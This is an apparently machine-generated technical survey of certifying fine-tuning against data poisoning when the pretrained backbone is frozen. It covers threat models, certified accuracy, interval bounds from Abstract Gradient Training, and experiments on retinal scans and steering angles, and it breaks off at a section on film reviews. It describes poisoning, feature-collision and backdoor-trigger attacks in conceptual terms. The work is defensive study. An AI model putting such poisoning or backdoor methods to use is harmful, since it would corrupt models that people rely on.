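# Certifying fine-tuning against data poisoning when the pretrained model is frozen

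## Frozen pretrained models, poisoned fine-tuning data and what a certificate states

Fine-tuning is the further training of a pretrained model on a smaller dataset for a particular task. Developers often leave the large pretrained model unchanged and train only a small part on top of it or inside it. The smaller dataset may come from the open internet or from users, and a person who can alter some of it may be able to steer the finished model. This is called data poisoning. Defences that search for traces of known attacks can fail against new ones. A certificate, by contrast, is a mathematical proof that no alteration within a stated limit can change a given prediction, or push accuracy below a given value.

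Freezing the pretrained model should make it easier to certify fine-tuning against data poisoning, because an attacker who corrupts the fine-tuning data can then change only a few weights. How much easier depends on which weights the developers train and on what the attacker may alter.

### The fixed part and the trained part

The pretrained model, or backbone, is a function φ that turns an input x, such as a photograph, into a list of numbers, the feature vector z = φ(x). A small model h with weights w, the head, turns z into a prediction. The whole system is h_w(φ(x)), and fine-tuning chooses w but leaves φ unchanged.

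In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) set out to make an image backbone that works well frozen, so that one pass of an image through it can serve many tasks. The resulting model, from Meta, has 7 billion parameters. A fixed backbone also saves work during training. For some of the classifiers in *CanViT* (2026), a paper on vision models, the researchers ran the images through smaller DINOv3 backbones beforehand, stored the feature vectors on disk and trained on the stored vectors alone. The training set is then a table of pairs (z_i, y_i), and changing w does not alter any z_i.

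The simplest head is linear. It computes one score per class, Wz + b, and picks the class with the highest score. With a backbone that outputs 768 numbers and a task with ten classes, the head has 7,690 weights. *FCert* (Wang, Zou and Jia, 2024) describes this recipe, known as linear probing, as a standard choice when a user has only a few labelled examples. A head can also have several dense layers, in which every unit receives every output of the layer before. Such a head can fit more complicated tasks, but the weights of one layer multiply those of the next, so uncertainty about the first compounds uncertainty about the second.

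An adapter goes inside the backbone. The best-known kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), takes a fixed d × d weight matrix W₀ in some layer and adds a small trainable correction, so that the layer's output for an incoming vector u becomes

W₀u + (α/r)BAu,

where A has r rows and d columns, B has d rows and r columns, and α is a scaling constant. Since r is much smaller than d, the correction has 2rd weights where W₀ has d². With r = 8, *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of a Multi-Stream Vision-Language Framework for Blind Image Quality Assessment* (2026) reports 995,328 trained weights on a backbone of 429 million, or 0.23%.

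Training an adapter also leaves the pretrained weights fixed, but the feature vector becomes φ_w(x), which changes with every training step and so can't be computed once and stored. An adapter has few trained weights, as a head does, but because its features aren't fixed, a proof about it must also follow training through the frozen layers.

Keeping the pretrained features fixed sometimes lowers accuracy substantially. *AdapterTune* (Khazem, 2026) compared a linear head, adapters plus a head (about 1% of the weights) and full fine-tuning on the same image backbones. On photographs of house numbers, one backbone reached 65.5% with the head alone and 97.5% with either of the other two. On pet breeds, the head alone reached 93.3%, adapters 94.3% and full fine-tuning only 86.6%. All three methods used the same training recipe, which may have suited full fine-tuning badly and partly explain its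 low score on pet breeds. The pattern is still plausible, because a head does well where the pretrained features already separate the classes. *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (Tayebi Arasteh, Shaigan and colleagues, 2025) found that frozen features from the 7-billion-parameter DINOv3 did worse on chest X-rays than fully tuned models of 86 to 89 million parameters. For some tasks, then, the model that is easiest to certify is not the most accurate one.

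### What the attacker may change, and to what end

Let D be the fine-tuning dataset of N pairs, each an input x_i and a label y_i, and let T(D) be the set of all datasets the attacker could turn D into. T defines the threat model.

The narrowest attacker can only flip labels. For this attacker, *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) defines T(D) as the set of all datasets that have the same inputs as D and differ from it in at most r labels.

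A second attacker slightly alters up to n inputs, replacing x_i with some x̃_i such that ‖x̃_i − x_i‖ ≤ ε. Under the ℓ∞ norm, each pixel can change by at most ε, while under the ℓ₂ norm, the limit applies to the Euclidean distance over all pixels together. If the labels are unchanged, this is clean-label poisoning, and a person checking the data would see a correctly labelled picture.

The most powerful attacker can replace n examples with anything, insert new ones or remove some. These variants are easy to confuse. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) defines removal and replacement separately, and its replacement keeps the size of the dataset constant. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) gives one of the most flexible definitions so far, with separate limits on the number of altered examples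 and on the changes to each training input, each label and the input at test time. However, it excludes insertion and deletion, so a proof under this definition does not cover an attacker who adds many extra reviews to a dataset.

All these definitions limit what the attacker can alter. Researchers normally assume that the attacker knows everything else, including the backbone's weights, the starting value of w and the order of the training data, so the guarantee does not depend on keeping any of this secret.

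Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, distinguish three aims an attacker may have. The first is to make the model worse overall. The second is to change particular predictions. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) gives the example of a loan applicant who poisons the lender's data so that the trained model approves one application. The third is to plant a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally unless an input contains a chosen trigger, such as a traffic cone that makes a lane-detection system misread the markings.

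Backdoors complicate the proof because the attacker alters the test input as well as the training data, which is the reason for Rose and Oprea's fourth limit. Other defences train many models on separate parts of the data and combine their predictions by vote. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that the certificates from these defences cover backdoors on the assumption that the trigger would have no effect without poisoned training data. That assumption is false if the pretrained backbone already responds to the trigger.

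### The certificate

Let M(D) stand for the weights that training produces from D. A certificate for the input x is a proof that

h_{M(D′)}(φ(x)) = h_{M(D)}(φ(x)) for every D′ in T(D).

The certified radius of x is the largest budget for which this holds, although in practice a method may establish only a lower bound on it. Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues use a more general form, in which any property of the trained weights can replace the equality, for example accuracy above 80% on some test set.

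The same backbone φ appears on both sides of the equation. Every certificate for this kind of fine-tuning takes the backbone as given. Wang and colleagues, for instance, assume the attacker knows all of its parameters but cannot change them. A backbone that already contains a backdoor can therefore satisfy the equation with the same wrong answer on both sides.

Even with a sound backbone, a prediction that is certified not to change can be wrong. For example, a classifier that labels every image "cat", whatever its training data, has an unlimited certified radius on every input. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, which *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (Lai, Xue and colleagues, 2025) defines as the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and provably keeps classifying the same way. Suppose a model classifies 90 of 100 test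 images correctly and the proof succeeds for 70 images. If 65 images meet both conditions, the model's certified accuracy is 65%.

Earlier proofs of robustness to data poisoning bounded a model's overall error, usually under assumptions about how the data arise. In *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020) argued that such a bound offers little reassurance when the model decides who receives a loan or parole, since a determined attacker could still target one person, so they certified each prediction separately.

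The definition starts from D, but a defender has only the received dataset, which someone may already have poisoned. For label flips, bounded changes and replacements, a certificate computed from the received data still shows that the clean data would have led to the same prediction. These changes are symmetric, so if the received data differ from the clean data in at most n examples, the clean data differ from the received data in at most n examples too. Removal on its own is not symmetric, because undoing a removal is an insertion.

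Certificates also depend on the training run. Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues fix the initial weights, the order of the examples and settings such as the learning rate, so their proof covers one run, and a new random seed requires a new proof. Methods that add random noise often leave a small chance that the certificate is wrong instead. Rose and Oprea train 10,000 models on their handwritten-digit task and accept a failure probability of 0.001.

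In the terms of formal verification, a certification method is sound if every guarantee it issues is true, and complete if it can find every true guarantee of that kind. Suppose a prediction survives any 12 label flips, but some set of 13 would change it. A sound but incomplete method might certify it against only 5 flips. A method that certified it against 15 would be unsound, and its guarantees could not be trusted. When an incomplete method fails to certify a prediction, that failure is not evidence that an attack exists.

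Complete certification takes a lot of computation. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* proves that finding the exact robustness of a linear classifier's prediction is NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm is fast in every case, and provides a lower and an upper bound instead. Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, compute exact answers by writing the attack, the whole training run and the test as a single optimisation problem, but only for small linear models. A faster method encloses all the weights that training could reach in a box and checks the prediction over the entire box. This method is sound because the box includes all reachable weights, but incomplete because the box also contains weights that no attack can produce.

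### What freezing does to each threat

A frozen backbone helps a great deal against label flips. The attacker does not change the inputs and φ is fixed, so the defender knows every feature vector z_i exactly. For example, developers might train a linear head for two classes, labeled 0 and 1, by gradient descent on the logistic loss. Example i contributes the gradient (σ(w·z_i) − y_i)z_i, where σ is the logistic function. At any given w, flipping y_i changes that contribution by a known vector, either z_i or −z_i. The only other uncertainty is in w, which flips may have changed at earlier steps.

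Rosenfeld and colleagues point out that their label-flip certificates stay valid for any features, although poor features lower accuracy. One easily overlooked condition is that φ must not have learned from labels the attacker can change. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, meet this condition in their voting method for label flips by letting each model learn from all the inputs but only its own share of the labels.

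A small change to an input is harder to handle. The feature vector can lie anywhere in the region {φ(x̃) : ‖x̃ − x‖ ≤ ε}, and nobody can describe that region exactly for a deep network, so the defender needs an outer bound. The defender can propagate intervals through the backbone layer by layer, but Sosnin and colleagues warn that such bounds tend to weaken exponentially with depth, and the backbone contains most of the layers. Alternatively, the defender can find a constant L with ‖φ(x̃) − φ(x)‖ ≤ L‖x̃ − x‖. Lai and colleagues obtain one by smoothing the backbone with random noise on its input. With either method, the defender knows the backbone's weights because they are frozen, but the proof must still account for all its layers.

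Freezing the backbone also helps the attacker, who can compute poisoned images in advance because the backbone never changes. In a feature-collision attack, which Wang and colleagues use as their example, the attacker adds a small change δ to an image x so that ‖φ(x + δ) − φ(x_test)‖ is small, where φ is the backbone's feature map. The poisoned image looks like an ordinary member of its class, but its feature vector is close to that of the targeted test image.

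If an attacker can replace an example arbitrarily, the limit ε no longer applies. The new feature vector can be anything the backbone can output, and one extreme vector could change the head a lot. The training method therefore has to cap the influence of each example. Sosnin, Müller and colleagues clip gradients. If clipping keeps every coordinate of an example's gradient between −κ and κ, then replacing n examples in a batch of b can shift each coordinate of the average gradient by at most 2nκ/b when the weights are held fixed. Wang and colleagues discard the largest and smallest distances between feature vectors before averaging the rest. Levine and Feizi let each inserted or deleted example affect only one model's vote. All three methods change the learning procedure, whereas a label-flip proof can often apply to ordinary training without changing it.

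A flipped label can weaken a guarantee more than a slightly altered input, because the label changes from 0 to 1 while the input changes only by ε. On a toy problem with a small network, Sosnin, Müller and colleagues found that 5 flipped labels per batch loosened their bounds about as much as 200 slightly altered inputs.

### Counting the budget

Papers often give the budget as a single number, but the same number can describe very different attacks. For example, if a dataset has 1,000 examples, split into five classes of 200, and training reads it in ten batches of 100, a budget of 10 means the following:

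| What the budget counts | Most examples the attacker can alter | Share of the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Insertions plus deletions in the whole dataset | 5 | 0.5% |
| Altered examples in the whole dataset | 10 | 1% |
| Altered examples in each class | 50 | 5% |
| Altered examples in each batch | 100 | 10% |

All four conventions are in use. Levine and Feizi count insertions plus deletions in their general method, so altering one example counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion, but they count flips in their label-flip method. Mohgaonkar and colleagues also count flips over the whole dataset. Wang and colleagues give results both for T poisoned examples in total and for T in each class. Sosnin, Müller and colleagues count per batch.

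A certificate for 10 altered examples per batch also covers any 10 altered examples in the dataset, because no batch can then contain more than 10. It also covers 100 if they are spread evenly across ten batches. But it does not cover every set of 11, because an attacker who knows the order of the data could put all 11 in the same batch.

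## Bounding gradient descent on a linear head and on a whole network

Most heads and networks are trained by gradient descent. At each step, the training program takes a batch of examples, computes how the average loss would change if each weight increased slightly (the gradient), and moves each weight a short distance in the direction that lowers the loss. Altered examples change the gradient and therefore the weights. Abstract Gradient Training (AGT), the method of Sosnin and colleagues, runs ordinary training while keeping an interval for each weight. Together, the intervals form a box that contains all the weights training could reach under an allowed attack.

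AGT applies to both a single linear layer and a deep network, so comparing the two shows fairly directly what freezing the backbone changes. Each step is much easier to bound when only a linear head is trained. But the intervals still widen at every step, and over a long training run this widening matters more than the easier bounds.

### One training step

Let [w_j⁻, w_j⁺] be the interval for weight j, η the learning rate (which scales each step), b the batch size, and n the number of examples per batch that the attacker may alter. Both ends of the interval start at the weight's initial value, because the attacker does not choose that value.

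In each step, AGT bounds the gradient of every example i with respect to every weight j in two ways:

- g_ij⁻ and g_ij⁺ are bounds for the example as received, for any weights in the current box. They cover the effects of attacks on earlier batches.
- G_ij⁻ and G_ij⁺ are bounds for the same box that also cover every change the attacker may make to example i.

Since the attacker can alter only n examples in the batch, AGT adds up the g bounds for all b examples and then adds the n largest extra contributions:

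D_j⁺ = (1/b) [ Σ_i g_ij⁺ + the sum of the n largest values of (G_ij⁺ − g_ij⁺) ]

The lower bound D_j⁻ uses g_ij⁻ and the n most negative values of (G_ij⁻ − g_ij⁻). The step then moves both ends of the interval:

w_j⁻ ← w_j⁻ − ηD_j⁺

w_j⁺ ← w_j⁺ − ηD_j⁻

The lower end moves by the largest gradient that any allowed attack could cause, and the upper end by the smallest. So if the box contained all the reachable weights before the step, it still contains them afterwards. Since the box contained them at the start of training, it also contains them at the end. The same argument works for optimisers with momentum, such as Adam.

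AGT treats each batch separately and allows a new choice of n altered examples in each one. A real attacker alters an example once, and the same altered version comes up on every pass through the data. Allowing for more than a real attacker can do keeps AGT's bound sound but makes it looser.

Interval arithmetic takes at most about four times as much computation as the ordinary calculation, and Sosnin and colleagues put the typical overhead at less than double the normal training time. Their own timings vary more, from 0.25 seconds per step instead of 0.12 on household electricity data to 0.96 instead of 0.10 on medical images.

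If the attacker can replace an example with anything at all, G_ij⁺ has no finite value, so the training program has to clip every coordinate of each example's gradient to the range from −κ to κ. The upper bound becomes

D_j⁺ = (1/b) [ the sum of the b − n largest values of g_ij⁺ + nκ ],

where the g bounds now apply to clipped gradients. In the worst case, the attacker removes the n examples that pull the gradient down most and inserts n examples that each push it up by κ. The certificate holds only for a model trained with the same clipping. Clipping is common in differentially private training, which limits how much a model can reveal about any one person's data, but programs there usually shrink the whole gradient vector to a maximum length. Sosnin and colleagues cut each coordinate separately because that suits intervals better.

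Clipping also limits how fast the box can grow. Every average gradient lies between −κ and κ, so each interval widens by at most 2ηκ per step. A small κ therefore keeps the box narrow, but the model also learns less from honest examples.

After the last step, AGT uses the box to certify predictions. For a test input, it computes the lowest score of the predicted class and the highest score of every other class over all weights in the box. If the predicted class's lowest score is above every other class's highest score, no allowed attack can change the prediction. In a linear head, each class has its own weights, so a single point in the box can give the predicted class its lowest score and another class its highest. The check is therefore exact over the box, and any looseness in the certificate comes from the box itself.

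### The update for a linear head

Take a linear head for two classes, with labels 0 and 1 and the logistic loss. (A bias term is just one more weight, whose feature always equals 1.) Recall that the gradient for example i is its prediction error times its feature vector:

(σ(w·z_i) − y_i) z_i

If the attacker can only flip labels, z_i is fixed and the score w·z_i lies between

s_i⁻ = Σ_j min(w_j⁻z_ij, w_j⁺z_ij) and s_i⁺ = Σ_j max(w_j⁻z_ij, w_j⁺z_ij).

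The logistic function σ is increasing, so the prediction error lies between σ(s_i⁻) − y_i and σ(s_i⁺) − y_i. Multiplying these two numbers by z_ij gives g_ij⁻ and g_ij⁺, in reverse order if z_ij is negative. For each example and each weight, these bounds are exact, because some weights in the box attain them.

The attacker's extra contribution is even simpler, because a flip adds a known vector v_i to the gradient, with v_i = z_i if y_i = 1 and v_i = −z_i if y_i = 0. Then

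D_j⁺ = (1/b) [ Σ_i g_ij⁺ + the sum of the n largest values of max(0, v_ij) ].

The last term does not depend on the weights. A defender with stored feature vectors can compute it for every batch before training begins.

With more than two classes, the head has a row of weights per class, and the gradient for row c is (p_c − 1)z_i if c is the correct class and p_c z_i otherwise, where p_c is the predicted probability of class c. AGT must bound each p_c from intervals on all the scores. For example, with ten classes and scores between −1 and 1, each probability can range from 0.015 to 0.45. The ten upper bounds add up to 4.5, although the probabilities must add up to 1. AGT updates each row as if its own worst case had occurred, so the box includes many combinations of weights that no training run could produce.

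### Which uncertainty a frozen backbone removes

When training updates the whole network, almost every quantity in the calculation is uncertain. The outputs of one layer and the weights of the next are both intervals, and AGT has to multiply them. If a weight and its incoming value both lie between 0.9 and 1.1, their product can be anything from 0.81 to 1.21, so an uncertainty of 10% in each becomes about 20% in the product. The uncertainty grows this way in every layer on the way to the output, and again when the program works backwards through the layers to find the gradients.

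Networks also contain ReLUs, units that pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. A ReLU passes the gradient back unchanged if its input was positive and blocks it otherwise. If the input's interval runs from −0.01 to 0.5, AGT must allow for both cases, so the gradient interval for the weights feeding into that unit includes both zero and the full value.

All of these difficulties disappear for a linear head when the backbone is frozen and the inputs are unaltered. The backbone's weights are fixed, its ReLUs have known states on every training example, and the only uncertain factor in the gradient is the prediction error. The number of weights that need intervals also falls from millions to a few thousand. Some of the difficulty returns if the head has a hidden layer.

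Freezing does not remove the looseness that comes from treating each weight separately. AGT picks the n worst examples for weight 1, then the n worst for weight 2, and so on, and these are usually different examples. As an extreme case, suppose every example in a batch has the label 1 and a single non-zero feature, equal to 1, and each of 768 features occurs in some example. One flipped label can then move only one weight, but AGT's box lets all 768 move at once. For a test input in which every feature equals 1, the uncertainty in the score after one step is 768 times too large. Real feature vectors overlap, so the error is normally smaller, but it tends to grow with the number of features.

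### Why the intervals keep widening

The other remaining problem affects even a model with one weight. The following example, which is not from any of the papers, uses a model with a single weight w, one feature that always equals 1, and the squared loss ½(w − y)², whose gradient is w − y. The learning rate is 0.1, each batch has 100 examples, and the attacker can move one label per batch up or down by 1.

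The attack can shift ȳ, the average label in a batch, by at most 0.01. Each step of ordinary gradient descent replaces w with w − 0.1(w − ȳ) = 0.9w + 0.1ȳ, so it shrinks any earlier deviation by 10% and adds at most 0.001. After t steps, the attacker can have moved w by at most 0.01(1 − 0.9^t), which never exceeds 0.01.

AGT computes an interval for w and an interval for the gradient, then subtracts 0.1 times the gradient interval from the interval for w as if the two were independent. If the interval for w has half-width r, the gradient interval has half-width r + 0.01, and the new half-width is r + 0.1(r + 0.01) = 1.1r + 0.001. After t steps, the half-width is therefore 0.01(1.1^t − 1).

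| Steps | Largest true deviation | Half-width of AGT's interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 |
| 20 | 0.0088 | 0.057 |
| 50 | 0.0099 | 1.16 |
| 100 | 0.0100 | 138 |

AGT's bounds match the true range of the weight after one step, but quickly become too wide. In real training, a weight that is too high has a larger gradient, which pulls it back. AGT's interval arithmetic pairs the highest possible weight with the gradient of the lowest possible weight, a combination that can't occur, so it expands deviations that gradient descent would shrink. This happens even though the model has only one weight and no hidden layers or ReLUs.

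Intervals widen faster when there are more weights. Suppose a linear head has 768 features, each +1 or −1 and uncorrelated within the batch, with the same squared loss and learning rate. Training still shrinks every deviation by 10% per step. But the uncertainty in each prediction is now the sum of the uncertainties in 768 weights, so each interval becomes at least 1 + 0.1 × 768 = 77.8 times as wide in a single step. Intervals grow much more slowly with the logistic loss, because a predicted probability can't leave the range from 0 to 1. For features of this size, each interval widens by little more than the learning rate per step. The logistic loss and clipping both make the growth steady instead of exponential, but the intervals still never shrink.

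In *FullCert*, Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2024) found the same problem in a closely related method, which covers an attacker who can slightly alter every training example and the test input. Subtracting one interval from another adds their widths, so after each step the width of a weight's interval is always its old width plus η times the width of the gradient's interval. They also analysed convergence in a simplified setting with a single best solution. Once the box contains that solution, the interval calculation can no longer guarantee that a step moves towards it, and the bounds start to diverge.

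They concluded that training should use few steps and that small steps help. The one-weight example supports using few steps, but not small steps on their own. A lower learning rate narrows the box only if the model also learns less in total. Training for 200 steps at a learning rate of 0.01 has roughly the same effect as 20 steps at 0.1, but the half-width is 0.063 instead of 0.057.

*MIBP-Cert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2024), by the same three researchers, removes part of the problem. It writes the whole step, including the subtraction, as one optimisation problem and uses a solver to find the true minimum and maximum of each new weight. In the one-weight example, this gives the exact deviation, so the intervals can stay the same width or shrink. The method was tested on Two-Moons, a standard set of points in two interleaving half circles, where the attacker could alter every input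 slightly. For changes of up to 0.0001, MIBP-Cert, AGT and FullCert all reached a certified accuracy between 83% and 84%. For changes of up to 0.01, MIBP-Cert reached 81.4%, AGT 69.0% and FullCert 71.5%. The advantage of exact steps is clear, but FullCert's lead over AGT means little because its result varied by 11.2 percentage points between random seeds.

That advantage takes a lot of computation, because the method solves two optimisation problems per weight in every step. For the head with 7,690 weights described earlier, that would be 15,380 per step. Each problem also becomes harder as the batch and the permitted changes grow.

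Even when each step is solved exactly, the result is still reduced to a box, which can't represent that two weights always move together. Sosnin and colleagues measured how much this widens the intervals for a linear model with ten weights and fixed features, trained on 128 points for 14 steps, with one flipped label. The total width of AGT's intervals was 339.7. When they solved each step exactly but returned to a box after every step, it was 198.5. When they solved the whole training run as one problem, it was 15.3, and checking every possible single flip confirmed that the attacker could reach the ends of these narrower intervals. The last figure is also smaller because the attacker must keep the same flipped label throughout training, so the box doesn't account for all of the difference. Still, AGT's intervals were about 22 times too wide in total after only 14 steps, on a small linear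 model with fixed features, which is close to the easiest case for a frozen pretrained model.

### Width, depth, batch size and learning rate

Sosnin and colleagues tested how these choices affect AGT by training networks to predict household electricity use from 11 features, using a dataset of about two million examples. Their standard network had one hidden layer of 50 units and trained for a single pass of about 205 steps, in batches of 10,000. They tracked the highest and lowest test error that any allowed attack could produce. In the runs that compared training choices, the attacker could change up to 100 examples per batch, by at most 0.01 in each feature.

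The bounds were looser for wider or deeper networks and tighter for larger batches. A higher learning rate sped up learning but also made the bounds loosen faster.

The one-weight example explains the last two results. The half-width there is the attacker's share of the batch, n/b, multiplied by (1 + η)^t − 1. A batch of 10,000 instead of 100 makes the interval 100 times narrower at every step, while a higher learning rate makes it grow faster. But the interval still grows exponentially with the larger batch. After 100 steps, its half-width would be 1.38 instead of 138, still far more than the true deviation of 0.0001.

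The electricity bounds remained informative even when the attacker could alter all 10,000 examples in each batch, as long as the changes were small. The setting was favourable, with a very large dataset, a small network and a single numerical output. Sosnin and colleagues also ran simple attacks on this task, altering 2,000 examples per batch by up to 0.02 per feature to push chosen weights in chosen directions. The attacked weights stayed close to their normal paths, well inside the intervals. Stronger attacks might have moved them further, so the gap between the attacked weights and the edges of the intervals does not directly measure how loose the bounds are.

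The same task was used to compare two ways of bounding the network's output. Plain interval arithmetic computes an interval for each unit, layer by layer, and ignores how units depend on the same inputs. CROWN, which other researchers designed for networks with fixed weights, bounds each unit by linear functions of the previous layer and traces these back to the input. Sosnin and colleagues extended it to uncertain weights. When the sign of a coefficient is uncertain, their version can't determine whether to use the upper or the lower linear function, so it uses a plain interval for that unit.

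CROWN gave narrower weight intervals for deeper networks, but plain intervals were sometimes narrower for shallow, wide ones. This is partly because multiplying several interval matrices from the input forwards gives a different width from multiplying them from the output backwards. Sosnin and colleagues computed both bounds in their other experiments and kept the tighter one for each value. They used only plain intervals for the gradients because linear bounds on the derivative of the loss were too loose. A linear head has a single layer, so both methods give the same interval for its score.

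### How far AGT can go in practice

Sosnin and colleagues acknowledge AGT's main limits. It assumes the worst case for every weight at once, which no real attack can achieve, so useful guarantees often require larger batches or fewer passes through the data than usual. The bounds are also weaker for tasks with many classes than for two-class tasks or numerical predictions, because the bounds on the loss are loose.

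Their experiment on handwritten digits shows how restrictive this can be. They trained a linear classifier on 32 features per image, making three passes with all 60,000 training images as one batch, so the model took only three gradient steps. A large network trained from random weights would learn very little in three steps.

This gives freezing a further, less direct benefit. If the backbone already separates the classes well, a head may reach good accuracy within the few steps that AGT can usefully bound. *FullCert* provides some support for this. It first trained models on 100 clean examples to various levels of accuracy, then continued with certified training on data that an attacker could alter. Models that started closer to their final accuracy ended with higher certified accuracy. Models that started from scratch reached 75% on Two-Moons and 60% on telling the digits 1 and 7 apart,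 where guessing gives about 50%. But the initial training used clean data from the same task, and all the weights kept changing afterwards, so the experiment is better evidence for the value of a good starting point than for freezing.

A direct test of freezing would train the same network on the same task twice, once updating only the head and once updating all the weights, and compare the certificates under the same attack. Neither of the two AGT papers reports such a comparison. The electricity results come closest, but they compare networks of different sizes, all with every weight trained. When Sosnin and colleagues fine-tuned larger models for medical images and for driving, they trained only the last layers and gave no certificate for training the whole network. Their work therefore does not measure how much freezing helps, although the calculations above leave little doubt that it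 does.

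## Retinal scans, steering angles and film reviews: certifying the last layers

In three published experiments, researchers used AGT to certify fine-tuning of only the last layers. One model classifies retinal scans, one predicts steering angles, and one labels film reviews as positive or negative. The guarantee's value is clearest in the retinal experiment, where it remained useful until the attacker could mislabel about a fifth of the new images in every batch.

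### Retinal scans

OCTMNIST is a public collection of 97,477 retinal scans, shrunk to 28 × 28 pixels, with one class for normal eyes and three for abnormalities. Sosnin and colleagues reduced the task to telling normal from abnormal. Their network has two convolutional layers, with 16 and 32 filters, followed by a dense layer of 100 units. They trained the whole network on scans that excluded drusen (small deposits under the retina), the rarest abnormality. Then they froze the convolutional layers and tuned the dense part to recognise drusen as abnormal too. Each fine-tuning batch held 6,000 images, 3,000 of them showing drusen, and the attacker could tamper only with the drusen images.

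The first stage of training used a method that makes a network robust to small changes in its input. If an attacker alters pixels, AGT has to carry an interval for each one through the convolutional layers, and robust training helps keep the resulting feature intervals narrow. A developer who downloads an ordinary backbone won't have this advantage. Robust training makes no difference when the attacker only flips labels, because the feature vectors are then exact.

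Sosnin and colleagues compare the certified accuracy with the accuracy of the original model, which a developer can always keep and which altering the new data cannot damage. Suppose the original model classifies 60% of the test images correctly, and fine-tuning on clean data would raise this to 85%. A guarantee of 70% means that fine-tuning will help even under the worst allowed attack. A guarantee of 55% is lower than the 60% the developer would get without fine-tuning, so the certificate doesn't support fine-tuning. Fine-tuning may still be the better choice, since an attack may never come and accuracy under the worst allowed attack may be higher than the bound.

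When the attacker could only flip labels, the guaranteed accuracy stayed above the original model's accuracy up to about 600 flips per batch, or 20% of the drusen images. When the attacker could only alter pixels, the guaranteed accuracy fell below that level once the changes exceeded 0.02 on about 500 images. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.02 is about 5 of 256 shades of grey, which is hard to see.

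These two thresholds are surprisingly close. In the earlier toy problem, 5 flipped labels loosened the bounds about as much as 200 slightly altered inputs, but here 600 flips do roughly the same harm as 500 altered images. The comparison is rough because the sizes of the changes differ between the two tasks. The frozen layers probably explain part of this difference, since freezing helps much more against flipped labels than against altered images.

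The 20% figure applies to each batch. Over the whole dataset, the guarantee covers any 600 flips, or 7.7% of the 7,754 drusen images, and covers more only if the flips are spread across batches. The paper gives two figures for the share of new images in a batch. The appendix on settings lists 30%, which would make 600 flips a third of the drusen images in a batch, but 50% is more likely to be right because the main text and a later attack test both use it.

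Sosnin and colleagues tested an attack that labelled randomly chosen drusen images as healthy. Accuracy dropped significantly but stayed within the certified bounds, as it must if the method is sound. Random label flips are a weak attack, though, so the test is little help in judging how loose the bounds are.

The guarantee weakens further if an attacker can replace images and labels with anything, and training must then clip gradients. The clipping limit trades ordinary accuracy against certified accuracy, but published accounts differ on the direction. Sosnin and colleagues write that a higher limit improves certified accuracy and lowers ordinary accuracy. Wicker, Sosnin and colleagues (2024), in *Certification for Differentially Private Prediction in Gradient-Based Training*, found the reverse on a version of the same task with ordinary pretraining, where a lower limit made the model less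 accurate but let them certify more predictions. The second account fits the update formulas, in which a low limit keeps the box of reachable weights small, so the first is probably a slip.

In that second version, accuracy on the drusen images after fine-tuning ranged from about 60% to 86%, depending largely on the clipping limit. For small budgets, Wicker and colleagues could certify well over 90% of the test predictions against added and removed examples. When they allowed only removals, similar guarantees held for budgets up to five times as large, because the defender can already bound the gradients of the existing data, whereas each inserted example can push every weight as far as the clipping limit allows.

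Backdoors were much harder to certify, because the attacker may change the test image as well as the training images, by the same amount. Even with no poisoned training data, a change of 0.009 per pixel, or about two shades of grey, brought certified accuracy below 50%, worse than guessing. Without poisoning, AGT's box contains only the actual trained weights, so the low certified accuracy comes entirely from the change to the test image, and training fewer layers can't fix it. Sosnin and colleagues point out that tighter verification methods could improve the bound at test time, but they also consider the network itself highly susceptible to such changes, despite its robust pretraining.

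### Steering angles

PilotNet predicts a car's steering angle from a camera image. Sosnin and colleagues used a version with convolutional layers of 24, 36, 48 and 64 filters, followed by dense layers of 100, 50 and 10 units. They pretrained it on videos 2 to 6 of a Udacity driving dataset, then fine-tuned only the dense layers on video 1, which has difficult lighting. The attacker could change only the labels, shifting up to n steering angles per batch by at most ν each.

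Fine-tuning on clean data reduced the error on video 1. The certified upper bound on the mean squared error rose with the number of altered labels, n, and it rose much faster for larger ν because of the loss function. The loss is the squared error (ŷ − y)², where ŷ is the predicted angle and y the label, so moving the label by ν changes the derivative with respect to the prediction by 2ν. In the first training step all the weights are known, so doubling ν exactly doubles what the attacker adds to each gradient bound. Doubling n at most doubles it, because AGT counts the most influential examples first.

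One experimental setting allowed an attacker to alter 300 labels per batch of 10,000, with ν = 0.01. At the first step, this attacker can shift the average derivative by at most 2 × 0.01 × 300/10,000 = 0.0006. Flipping a label in a two-class task with the logistic loss changes that example's derivative by 1, so 300 small changes of angle can change the derivatives by as much in total as six flips.

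This makes the PilotNet attacker one of the weakest that AGT can model. Sosnin and colleagues note that, in tasks with a numerical output, changing a label loosens the bounds less than changing an input by the same amount. An uncertain input affects both the prediction and the gradient calculation, while an uncertain label affects only the gradient calculation. They measured the error on video 1, which also supplied the fine-tuning images, so the result applies to one stretch of driving in poor light.

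AGT lengthened each step by about a quarter, from 42 seconds to 53, whereas it made each step on the retinal scans almost ten times as slow. The increase was probably smaller here because unaltered images need no intervals in the convolutional layers, where most of PilotNet's computation takes place.

### Film reviews

Wicker and colleagues ran the third experiment to protect privacy. Differentially private systems often hide each person's influence by adding random noise to the model's answers. They need less noise if a proof shows that adding or removing a few people's data could not change a prediction. The same proof certifies the prediction against an attacker who adds or removes training examples, and AGT computes the same box of weights in both cases.

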